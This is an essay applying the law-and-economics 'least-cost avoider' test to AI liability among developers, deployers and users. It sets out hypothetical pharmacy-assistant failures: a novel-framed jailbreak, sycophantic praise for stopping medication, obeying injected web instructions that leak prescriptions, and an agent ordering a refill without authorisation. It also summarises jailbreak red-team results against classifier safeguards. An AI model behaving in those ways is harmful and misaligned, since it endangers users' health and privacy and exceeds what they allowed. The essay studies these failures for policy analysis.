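# Who can prevent AI failures most cheaply, and who bears the cost: jailbreaks, sycophancy, prompt injection and agent overreach

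## The test and the parties it compares

The least-cost avoider, also called the "cheapest cost avoider", is the party who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. The idea comes from law and economics, the field that studies how legal rules affect behavior. The test is to find the least-cost avoider and make it bear the loss, so that it has a reason to take the precaution. A precaution is anything a party does, at some cost, to make a harm less likely or smaller. Scholars developed the test for smoke, straying cattle and car crashes, and now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the company that trained a model, the business that sells a product based on it and the person using that product may each have had a chance to prevent the same harm.

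### A railway, a farmer and some sparks

The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, discussed steam engines whose sparks set fire to crops beside the track. He argued that protecting the crops would harm the railway and letting the trains run freely would harm the farmer, so the aim should be to avoid the larger loss. He was objecting to the usual view, which he found in Arthur Pigou's work, that the railway should pay because it does the damage.

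Suppose, using figures that are not Coase's own, that sparks from a railway burn $100 of crops a year. The railway could stop them with a device costing $30, or the farmer could leave the strip by the track unplanted and lose $50 of profit. If the railway is liable, it buys the device rather than pay for the crops. If it is not liable, the farmer would rather pay it $40 to fit the device than lose $50, and the railway gains $10 by agreeing. If the device instead cost $50 and the unplanted strip $30, the farmer would leave the strip bare under either rule, and a liable railway would pay him to do so. The parties choose the cheaper precaution whoever is liable, and the law affects only how much money each ends up with.

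Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. Medema (2014), in *Juris Prudence*, gives the typical version, in which parties with clear rights and no bargaining costs will reach the same efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start.

Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Suppose this costs $25. A deal would save only $20 (the $50 strip less the $30 device), so nobody makes one. If the farmer has no claim against the railway, he leaves the strip bare, even though the cheaper device would have worked. The choice of law matters in this case because making the railway liable produces the cheaper precaution without a bargain.

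The problem grows with the number of people. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, as Medema recounts, thought bargains among strangers would usually fail, because gathering everyone is expensive and some will wait for their neighbours to pay. He was more hopeful about parties who already had a contract. The same distinction applies to AI. A company that licenses a model to a business can negotiate over who pays for what, but a third party, meaning someone harmed by an AI system who has no contract with anyone in the chain, has no opportunity to negotiate.

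Coase gave an example to show why the railway should not always pay for the crops it burns. Two trains a day provide services worth $250 a year, cost $100 to run and burn $120 of crops. The second train is wasteful because it adds $100 of services but costs $50 to run and burns another $60 of crops. Liability would stop the second train if farmers planted as before, but a farmer who is sure of compensation no longer cares whether the crop burns, and plants right up to the track. Coase supposed that the damage would then double. Even a single train would lose money ($150 of services against $50 of running costs and $120 of compensation) and the railway would shut, although on these figures the country would be $20 better off with both trains than with none. Coase acknowledged that other figures would favour liability, but the example shows that victims take precautions too, and that full compensation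 can stop them from doing so.

### Calabresi's aim and the Hand formula

Calabresi (1970), in *The Costs of Accidents*, defined the goal of accident law as reducing the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. Both costs count because a town that spends $1 million to prevent $100,000 of crashes makes itself poorer, even if its roads are safer. In practice, Calabresi proposed finding the cheapest cost avoider and making that party legally responsible.

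Richard Posner, a federal judge and another founder of the field, returned to the book 35 years later in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005). He called the cheapest-avoider idea a "justifiably influential simplification" but complained that Calabresi never made clear what fairness required. His bigger complaint was that Calabresi had dismissed the existing system, which makes careless people pay, without studying how it worked. Posner thought judges might already be weighing costs against benefits when they decided who had been careless, and pointed to a formula that one of them had written down in 1947.

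The formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge called the *Anna C*. Two men from a tug readjusted the barge's mooring lines in New York harbour, and did it badly. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. It sank with its cargo of flour. Was the barge's owner careless to leave it unattended? Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). A party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

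B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. If the barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose on a given day and would then do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $500. An owner who could prevent that loss by paying an attendant $100 is careless not to. If the attendant cost $800, going without one would be reasonable.

The formula is not quite the same thing as the least-cost avoider test. A court applying it looks at one party at a time. Suppose a $100 attendant or a $300 mooring, the second of these the tug company's job, would each have prevented the whole $500 loss. Both companies fail Hand's formula if they do nothing, yet only the barge owner is the cheapest avoider. (Sometimes the best result needs precautions from both, which complicates the search for a single avoider.)

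### Three liability rules

Under negligence, a party is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable however careful it was. British railways were subject to both rules, according to the legal handbook that Coase quoted. A railway that ran steam engines without Parliament's authority had to pay for the fires they caused even if it had been careful. Most railways had that authority and paid only if they were negligent, for instance by leaving off a reasonable safety device. The two rules differ over fires that were not worth preventing, which the railway pays for under strict liability and the farmer pays for under negligence.

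Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. In the case of the barge *Anna C*, the Second Circuit blamed the collision equally on the tug's owner and the Grace Line, which had hired the tug and employed one of the two men. The barge's owner could collect all the collision damage from the Grace Line, which then had to seek half from the tug's owner. But the law capped what the tug's owner had to pay, and the Grace Line had to cover any shortfall. For the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented, the court split the loss in thirds and left one third with the barge's owner.

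### Four parties and one product

A pharmacy chain's online assistant might involve four parties. The developer is the technology company that trained the underlying language model and chose its safety training. The fine-tuner is a health-software firm that trained the model further on its own pharmacy data, for its own purpose. The deployer is the pharmacy chain, which built the model into a product that answers questions, reads messages and orders refills, and offers that product to customers. The user is the person or firm that gives the system its instructions, in this case a customer asking about tablets.

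One firm may hold several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, give the example of Google, which develops models and also deploys them in its Gemini products. Coase would have seen an advantage in this, because a manager within a single firm can decide what separate firms would have to bargain over.

When the roles belong to different firms, knowledge is divided among them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, and users who know their own uses but not the weaknesses. Deployers are in between, since they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. This matters for the test because a party can take a precaution at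 low cost only if it knows the precaution is needed.

The term "deployer" can be confusing because its meaning varies. Reed and colleagues count a firm that adapts a model as a deployer. The EU's AI Act refers to "providers" of models and systems, and uses "deployer" for the party that uses a system. A business customer that is only a user in the pharmacy example could therefore be a deployer under the Act.

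### Four ways to fail

A jailbreak is an input with which a user, usually on purpose, gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a customer might present a request for instructions on misusing a medicine as a scene from a novel, and the assistant writes the scene with the instructions included.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It does not require bad intent from anyone. For example, a customer says they plan to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, and the assistant praises the decision. The customer's message triggers the reply, but the tendency was already in the model.

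In a prompt injection, an outside attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The pharmacy assistant might follow invisible instructions on a supplier's page and send the customer's prescription list to a stranger. The customer may never see those instructions.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through other software as well as answering questions. Agent overreach occurs when an agent takes actions that its instructions did not authorise, with no attacker involved. For example, a customer asks the assistant whether a refill is due, and it orders one and charges the customer's card. Reed and colleagues attribute such surprises to the user setting the goal while the agent chooses how to achieve it.

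### Why the cheapest preventer is hard to name

Curl and Rozenshtein test the principle on a model that produces plausible but false medical information, which a user then relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims. The deployer could have added guardrails or warnings, a platform that spread the content could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked the information. Each step has a cost, and Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which would have been cheapest or most effective. They also cite the medical AI scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in a position to be the cheapest avoider.

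The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has measured, such as how many false claims more cautious training would remove and how many useful answers would be lost. It is also about what people owe each other. Someone may think that a patient could easily have phoned a doctor and still think that the company should have prevented the error.

Curl and Rozenshtein nevertheless offer some starting points. They place responsibility for unpredictable system failures, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), on developers and deployers, who can build protections around the model. They place responsibility for deliberate misuse on the user. For output that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, they suggest joint and several liability across the production chain, so that everyone in it has a reason to act.

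These are rough guides, and the first doesn't settle how developers and deployers should share the burden. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) studied this question with a theoretical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They found that holding the operator, the business running the system, liable can be worthwhile only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology changes.

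The guide for misuse depends heavily on who the user is. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Jack Solowey's 2024 commentary for the Cato Institute, in which he argued that a securities firm using a generic model is far better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law. That seems right for a firm with a compliance department, but it has little bearing on an anonymous person with a jailbreak. That person could avoid the harm at no cost by not causing it, but a court has to find them before it can make them pay.

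Prompt injection fits none of the three headings well, since the wrongdoer is neither the user nor anyone else in the chain.

### Preventing, owing and paying

Who can prevent a harm most cheaply, who should be liable for it and who is liable for it now are separate questions, but people who argue about AI liability often confuse them. The railway example shows how much the answers can differ. Even if engineers established that a spark device was the cheapest precaution, that would not settle whether the railway should pay for every fire, because making it pay might change what farmers plant beside the track. Under the British law that Coase described in 1960, a careful railway was liable only for claims of up to £200 for damage to farmland and crops.

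Deciding who should be liable involves more than the cost of a precaution. Calabresi's list of factors, which Medema reproduces, includes who can better judge the risk, who can build it into prices and who can insure against it more cheaply. The list should also include who has practical control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how American software providers have pushed risk management onto their end users, which works badly when those users have no practical control over the software.

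*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the many parties behind an AI agent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law does divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases over consequential decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

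## Finding the cheapest preventer when several parties can act

Learned Hand's formula weighs one party's precaution against one expected loss. When several parties can each do something, the amount to keep down is everything they spend between them plus whatever harm still occurs. Write x₁ for what party 1 spends on precautions, x₂ for what party 2 spends and so on up to party n, and H(x₁, …, xₙ) for the expected harm that remains. The aim is then to minimise

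x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ + H(x₁, …, xₙ).

If each extra dollar of precaution prevents less harm than the one before, every party that spends anything should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm. A party whose first dollar would prevent only 60 cents of harm should spend nothing. H depends on all the parties' spending together, so the right amount for a pharmacy chain depends on what the developer of its assistant has already done.

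### How precautions combine

Sometimes one precaution makes the others unnecessary. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, give the example of two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which somebody is drowning, where one rescuer is enough. In the pharmacy, the developer could stop the model from ever ordering opioids, or the chain could block such orders at its own checkout. If either block is completely reliable, paying for both is a waste. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reserve the term "least-cost avoidance" for situations like this, where only one party should act and the problem is to pick the right one.

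More often, each precaution adds some protection. Cautious training stops some bad medical advice, a filter on the chain's website catches some of the rest, and a customer who rings a doctor catches a little more. Each precaution is worth less once the others are in place, but it may still be worth having.

At the other extreme, no precaution works unless every party acts. Suppose the model can flag a dangerous combination of drugs, but the flag helps only if the pharmacy chain's software passes it to a pharmacist and the pharmacist reads it. Each of the three steps costs $10, and together they prevent $100 of harm (the figures are invented). Spending $30 on all three is worthwhile, but spending $20 on two of them prevents no harm, so it makes little sense to look for a single cheapest avoider.

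### What the liability rules do in each case

When one precaution is enough to prevent a harm, strict liability works well if it falls on the party who can take that precaution most cheaply. If it falls on someone else, they may still prevent the harm, but at a higher cost. A negligence rule can also lead the cheapest party to act, provided the court expects no care from the party whose precautions cost more.

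The traditional rule of contributory negligence was cruder, because a careless victim recovered nothing even from a careless injurer. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972; Spanish translation, *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*) gives the example of an injurer who could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and a victim who could prevent it for $50. The injurer may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend the $50 or lose the claim. If the victim spends the $50, the accident is prevented, but for $45 more than necessary. Abolishing the defence causes the opposite problem when the victim's precaution is cheaper, since a victim who is sure of compensation won't bother to take it. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed allowing the defence only when the injurer's precaution would have cost more than the victim's.

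When extra care by either side would further reduce the risk, both negligence and strict liability can get injurers and victims to take care. Under negligence, injurers take care to avoid liability, and victims take care because they bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability, injurers take care because they bear the losses, and victims take care as long as carelessness would forfeit their claim. When there are two potential injurers, such as a developer and a deployer, a court using negligence needs a standard for each. It should set each standard assuming the other party meets its own, or it will demand too much from both.

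The all-or-nothing case is harder. In the drug-warning example, a court can require all three steps, but if all three parties skip theirs, each can truthfully say that spending its own $10 would have changed nothing. Negligence works here only if the court judges each party as though the others had done their part. Strict liability for one party gives the other two no reason to act unless the liable party can pay or require them to do so.

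### Care is not the only thing that matters

A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that strict liability encourages both, because the driver pays for every accident, while negligence encourages only careful driving. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care never pays, and so has no reason to count the remaining risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. As a result, people drive carefully but too much.

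The same thing happens through prices when the injurer is a business. If careful taxi firms don't pay for the pedestrians they hit, fares are too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of the accidents. Similarly, suppose an AI assistant built with all reasonable care still gives harmful advice to one user in 10,000. Under negligence, the deployer can offer it to another million people without having to pay for the harm it will probably do to a hundred of them. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, note that opaque AI systems may increase the number of accidents in which no one was careless, which would make this gap in negligence more important.

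Courts could respond by requiring more care than would otherwise be efficient. Shavell found that this partly makes up for their inability to control how much people engage in an activity, since extra care makes the activity less attractive.

Strict liability also has a weakness when victims affect the risk. If drivers pay for all accidents except those caused by careless pedestrians, pedestrians will cross carefully but walk too much. Both sides would choose the right amount of activity only if each bore the whole loss, and no liability rule can make both bear it. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm achieves the efficient result, although negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whose activity matters more to reduce. When an AI agent harms a bystander, that seems to be the agent's activity, since the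 bystander was probably doing nothing unusual.

Customers, unlike bystanders, can take their business elsewhere. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, a dirty restaurant loses customers and liability adds nothing. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for cleaning its kitchen, and without liability none will clean enough. A negligence rule solves that problem. If diners misjudge even the average, they eat out too much or too little under negligence. Only strict liability corrects this, because the price of the meal then includes the risk.

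Durable goods are an exception. The owner of a power lawnmower decides how often to use it. If the manufacturer pays for every injury that happens despite careful use, the owner has no reason to mow less. A flat monthly subscription to a chatbot looks more like the lawnmower than the meal, because an extra question costs the user nothing.

Shavell left out the cost of running the courts, people's dislike of risk and the question of who deserves to pay. Any of these could change which rule is best in practice.

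### The tragedy of common safety

Often the parties don't know which of them is the cheapest avoider. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa studied a case in which two strangers could each prevent an accident completely. Each knows the cost of their own precaution but not the other's. After an accident, a court discovers both costs and makes the party with the cheaper precaution pay for the entire loss, following the least-cost avoider test.

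The result is too little care. A party that does nothing pays only if the other party also does nothing and turns out to have had the higher cost. Its expected bill is therefore

(chance that the other takes no care) × (chance that the other's cost is higher) × harm.

A party's precaution benefits the two parties together more than it benefits that party alone, because an accident does the same harm whoever the court holds liable. Each party's precaution also protects the other from liability, but neither is paid for that protection. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety", after the shared pasture that every herder overgrazes.

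They give a case in which each party's cost of taking care is equally likely to be anything from zero up to the size of the harm. If the harm is $100 and both parties follow the same rule, the best rule is to take care whenever it costs less than $50. This leaves a 25% chance of an accident and an average total cost of $50. Under the least-cost avoider test, the parties take care only when it costs less than about $38, which raises the chance of an accident to 38% and the total cost to about $53. If the loss is split equally regardless of fault, each party takes care only when it costs less than about $33, and the total cost rises to nearly $56.

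Making the same party pay every time works surprisingly well here. That party always takes care, so there are no accidents, and the average cost is $50, the same as under the best symmetrical rule. This supports picking a responsible party in advance and sticking to it, at least when the two parties' costs are similar or the chosen party's are usually lower. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa warn that it is not the best solution in general, because the chosen party's precaution will sometimes be very expensive.

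They prefer fines for failing to take care, whether or not an accident follows. In the $100 example, a $50 fine on each party would produce the best symmetrical result, and an inspector would only have to check whether each party took the precaution, not what it would have cost. They assume an ideal regulator, free from industry influence. Alternatively, the party with the cheaper precaution could refund the other's precaution if there is no accident. This gives the right incentives, but it would require a compensation claim every time an accident didn't happen.

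The same mathematics covers two potential injurers and a passive victim, so it applies to a developer and a deployer who might harm a third party. But they usually have a contract, and Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa expect contracting parties to learn each other's costs. That is plausible for a bank negotiating a large licence with a developer, but less so for a small shop that accepted standard terms online and doesn't know what another round of safety training would cost. Li and colleagues likewise say that bargaining over an AI system's risks may fail because separate firms hold different information about it.

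### A worked example with a million users

Suppose a developer's model reaches one million users through 1,000 deployers, each with 1,000 users. The average user faces $10 of expected harm, for a total of $10 million. The developer could fix the model for $2 million, which would remove 80% of the harm. Each deployer could install a filter for $5,000, which would remove 60% of the harm to its users. Each user could spend $6 worth of time and effort checking the answers, which would remove 50% of the harm to that user. If more than one party acts, each precaution removes its stated percentage of the harm left by the others.

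| Precaution | Total cost | Harm prevented on its own | Harm prevented after the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix | $2 million | $8 million | – |
| Filter at every deployer | $5 million | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| Vigilance by every user | $6 million | $5 million | $1 million |

The developer should act first, since its fix saves $6 million more than it costs and leaves only $2 million of harm. Adding a filter at every deployer would then cost $5 million and save only $1.2 million, although the filters would have been worth installing if the developer had done nothing. Vigilance by every user would cost more than it saves even if no one else acted.

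That calculation treats every deployer as average. Now suppose that 50 of them, perhaps clinics and debt advisers, account for half of the remaining harm, or $20,000 of expected harm each among their users. A $5,000 filter would prevent $12,000 of that harm, so these deployers should install one. The other 950 have about $1,050 of harm each, and a filter would prevent only about $630 of it. The fix and 50 filters would bring the total cost of precautions and remaining harm to $3.65 million, compared with $4 million for the fix alone.

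Users at the 50 high-risk deployers should check their answers only if their deployer has no filter, which they may have no way of knowing. Without a filter, each user faces $20 of harm, and spending $6 on checking would prevent $10 of it. With a filter, only $8 of harm remains, and the same $6 would prevent $4.

The order in which a court considers the parties can matter a great deal. Suppose again that all the deployers are alike. Each one fails Hand's formula if the court assumes nobody else acted, because it could have spent $5,000 to prevent $6,000 of harm. The developer fails too, even if every deployer has a filter, because its $2 million fix would still save $3.2 million. If everyone takes the precaution that a court might demand, the total cost is $7.8 million, about twice what it needs to be.

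Calabresi and Hirschoff pointed out that the cost of a safety measure should be spread over all the accidents it would prevent. If a $100 safety device would prevent ten similar accidents, preventing each one costs $10. Likewise, if a developer's fix costs $2 million and would prevent $8 million of harm across all users, those are the figures to compare, even though a developer defending a single lawsuit might compare the cost of the fix with the plaintiff's $5,000 loss.

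The big assumption is that someone knows these percentages. A developer might know how much harm a fix removes in its own tests without knowing how much it removes in use at a debt adviser.

### Who is best placed to decide?

Calabresi and Hirschoff thought that courts should usually leave Hand's calculation to the parties. A court should ask which party was in the best position to do the calculation and act on the result, and then make that party bear the loss. If the party is well chosen, it will take worthwhile precautions and pay for the accidents that aren't worth preventing, without the court having to decide which accidents those are.

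They still described this as a search for the cheapest cost avoider, but they also recognised that the party best placed to weigh the costs may not be the one best placed to act. In that case, they wrote in a footnote, the court has to compare the parties' advantages. This split causes much of the difficulty with AI. A developer can see how often its model fails across millions of conversations, but only the clinic can change what happens after the model has answered.

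Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the older test no longer works for AI. In a traditional accident, the party who could prevent the harm could often also judge whether prevention was worthwhile. With AI, courts tend to look at the person nearest the injury, such as a doctor, driver or loan officer, who seems able to prevent it but has no real control over the system that caused the risk. Segal would concentrate liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and govern the risk across the whole system. Signs of such a party include control of the training data, model design and monitoring infrastructure, and the ability to see harm across all users.

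Segal is right about the danger of blaming whoever is nearest. But a doctor who has no practical way of spotting a model's error was never the cheapest avoider, so this looks more like a misuse of the old test than a reason to abandon it. In the million-user example, the developer comes first under either approach, but the approaches differ on the 50 high-risk deployers. Placing all liability on the developer would leave those deployers with no reason of their own to install a $5,000 filter that saves $12,000. The developer would have to find them and require it. That might work well if the developer monitors how its model performs at each deployer, and badly if privacy rules or the deployers' own software prevent that monitoring.

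### What economists have found about AI users

Several economists have built models in which one firm makes an AI system and someone else uses it. The models differ mainly in what users get wrong or cannot see.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, consider an algorithm that makes predictions for a human user. For example, a doctor might buy a prediction about whether a patient has cancer. The maker chooses the algorithm's quality and price. The doctor can then put extra effort, which nobody else can observe, into judging whether treatment would benefit this patient. A bad decision may harm a third party who can do nothing about it.

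Making users fully liable works perfectly if they know how accurate the algorithm is. They will pay less for an algorithm that exposes them to more claims, so the maker loses money by cutting quality. If users overestimate the accuracy, the maker can sell them a worse algorithm without a matching fall in price. Making the maker fully liable prevents this, but users then no longer pay for harmful decisions, so they stop making the effort to use their own judgment. When that effort is worthwhile, the best split leaves users with just enough liability to keep them making it and puts the rest on the maker.

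Obidzinski and Oytana find that negligence generally does better than any split of the loss between maker and user. Under negligence, the maker pays for the whole loss if it falls short of a quality standard, and otherwise the user bears it. To apply this rule, a court must know what quality is worth paying for and check whether the maker achieved it. That may be feasible for a credit-scoring algorithm with a record of past predictions, but it seems much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

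*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), by the same economists, studies a different weakness. The better an automated system works, the less attentive its user becomes, and the worse things go when the user has to take over. The system in their example, perhaps a self-driving car, can have either of two levels of autonomy, and each takeover costs the user 40 units.

| Autonomy | Chance that the user must take over | Expected harm if so | Development cost | Total expected cost |
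|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best for society, but a quarter of users are "naive" and ignore the harm their inattention might cause, so they will pay only for the trouble the system saves them. If users are liable and the price is low enough for everyone, the maker earns 11 from low autonomy and 7 from high autonomy, so it chooses low. If the maker is liable, it loses 1 on low autonomy and earns 1 from high autonomy, so it chooses high.

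Liability does not fully solve the problem, because the maker can also raise its price. The other three quarters of users understand the risk and will pay 42 for high autonomy when the maker covers the harm. Selling only to them earns the maker 2. The naive users go without the system, although they would also benefit from it. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that more maker liability can improve the product but slow its spread.

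Their example supports maker liability less than they suggest. By their arithmetic, a liable maker could sell the low-autonomy system to the better-informed users at 26 and earn 5.5, more than it would from any other option. Maker liability would then produce neither the better system nor wider use, and society's total cost would be 44.5, compared with 41 if the users were liable.

In a second version, every user understands the problem and can make an effort to be more attentive. The best rule is then no liability for the maker. Users see how autonomous the system is and pay accordingly, so the maker already has the right incentive, and any liability would only make users less attentive.

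In the hallucination study discussed earlier, De Chiara and colleagues drop the assumption that buyers can see quality. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, has to choose between a safe course and a risky one that might harm a client. The AI system gives a recommendation that is either reliable or no better than a coin toss. The expert can check it at a cost and will catch some hallucinations. The developer can invest in making the system reliable more often, but the expert cannot observe that investment.

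This changes the result. If the expert is liable, the developer invests nothing, because it can't charge more for an improvement nobody can see. Making the developer liable gets it to invest, but the expert then has less to lose from trusting a bad recommendation.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a risky course that brings a gain of 4 but has a 30% chance of causing 20 in harm plus 4 in damage to the expert's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Under their formulas, a liable expert will not use a system that is reliable less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, the expert checks a recommendation to take the risky course, and above 89% the expert trusts it without checking. Combined profit is higher with the expert liable up to a starting reliability of about 65%, and with the developer liable above that. The percentages mean little outside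 this example, but they show how the best liability rule can change as the technology improves.

The switch comes well before experts stop checking because the developer's extra investment is already worth more than the checks. Improving experts' ability to catch hallucinations can also backfire, because the developer then expects to pay for fewer of them and may invest too little in preventing them.

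A compromise would make the developer pay only if the expert had checked the recommendation. Experts would then check more, but partly to protect themselves, and in the model they sometimes check recommendations that aren't worth checking. A court would also have to be able to tell whether they had checked, which is difficult because a professional can tick a box to show that a review took place without doing a proper one.

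De Chiara and colleagues show that when everyone can observe the system's accuracy, making the expert liable gives both sides the right incentives. Trustworthy public measurements of how often a model fails at a particular task, if available, might therefore be a simpler remedy that partly replaces developer liability. They would help less with users like those in the 2022 model, who overestimate accuracy, unless those users believed the measurements.

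### The case for making both answer

All three models leave each side something to do, which is an argument against putting the whole loss on one side. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, make a related argument based on how AI systems change after release. They propose a "liability matrix" that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how often a system is deployed and where the sources of potential harm in its data and training lie.

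Kretschmer and colleagues distinguish two ways a system's data can go bad. The world may change, so that a dataset that was accurate when the developer built the system becomes stale. Or people may change the data on purpose, for instance by attacking the system or by gaming it as websites game search rankings. Collecting new data and retraining the model can help with both but is expensive. They note that it may cost a single firm more than the firm gains, even when it is worthwhile for society.

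This resembles the drug-warning example, in which no step works alone. The deployer is often the first to see that answers have gone wrong, but often only the developer can retrain the model. Holding only the developer liable gives the deployer little reason to spend money recording failures, while a developer that isn't liable may never use the records a deployer keeps. If both bear part of the loss, each has a reason to act, provided its share is larger than the cost of acting.

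Kretschmer and colleagues are sceptical of having a human check the output, the precaution people most often suggest for deployers. There may be too much output to read, a sample may miss a rare but serious failure, and a reviewer may notice a problem too late to stop it. If they are right, a deployer's share of the loss should depend much more on what it can do to its software and records than on whether it had an employee checking the output.

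When either party could prevent the harm alone, as with the two blocks on opioid orders, splitting liability equally weakens both parties' reasons to act. An equal split was the worst of the rules in the $100 example above. However, *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) found that sharing losses may be the best option in some circumstances, once the model includes how much of an activity people undertake and how they spread the risk. Joint liability is therefore easier to defend where the developer and the deployer each control part of the solution than where one of them could have fixed the problem alone.

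## Jailbreaks by users

The least-cost avoider test seems easiest to apply to jailbreaks. The user could prevent the harm at no cost by not making the request, while any safeguard costs the developer or the deployer money, so the user is always the least-cost avoider.

That may be right about blame, but liability prevents harm only if the person expects to pay. Suppose a user could do $10 million of harm, owns $20,000 and sees a 5% chance of being identified. Their expected bill is $1,000. Raising the damages to $100 million would not change that, because they still have only $20,000 to lose. Criminal law can add prison, but the police first have to find the person, who may be using a false name in a country that won't extradite. This is the reason to look for what the legal scholar Kyle Logue calls the "cheapest deterrable" avoider.

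Many people who try jailbreaks are just curious, and the threat of losing an account may be enough to stop them, but the few who intend serious harm are probably the least worried about a lawsuit.

### What the developer's classifiers do

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it allows listing common medications but not purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model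 writes it and can stop it partway.

They ran two main tests, on different versions of the system. For the human test, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the version they tested was a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions.

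The automated test used a more practical version of the classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. It cut the share of jailbreak attempts that got through from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and would have refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is much cheaper to run because it does most of its checking with numbers the model has already calculated. A simple formula called a linear probe checks the model's internal activity as the model writes, and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Testers looked for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The table compares this system with the 2025 design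 and two designs in between.

| System | Computing overhead (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the last system's score comes from a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If that system were no more secure than the 2025 design, testers would still find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. Bounty hunters also failed to find a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the system in the third row, while experts outside the bounty programme found one with a lot of effort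 and automated tools.

More recent tests have concentrated on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers a similar combination of probe and classifier. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, tested it for about 74 hours with about 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most of a field. In four sessions its testers produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only because a second, weaker model supplied critical steps. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

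Results differ between laboratories. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. The test measures whether a model can tell dangerous topics from harmless ones, which is not quite the same as resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

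People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards and posted screenshots. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. A court deciding whether a safeguard had failed would have to resolve the same disagreement.

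### The cost per query

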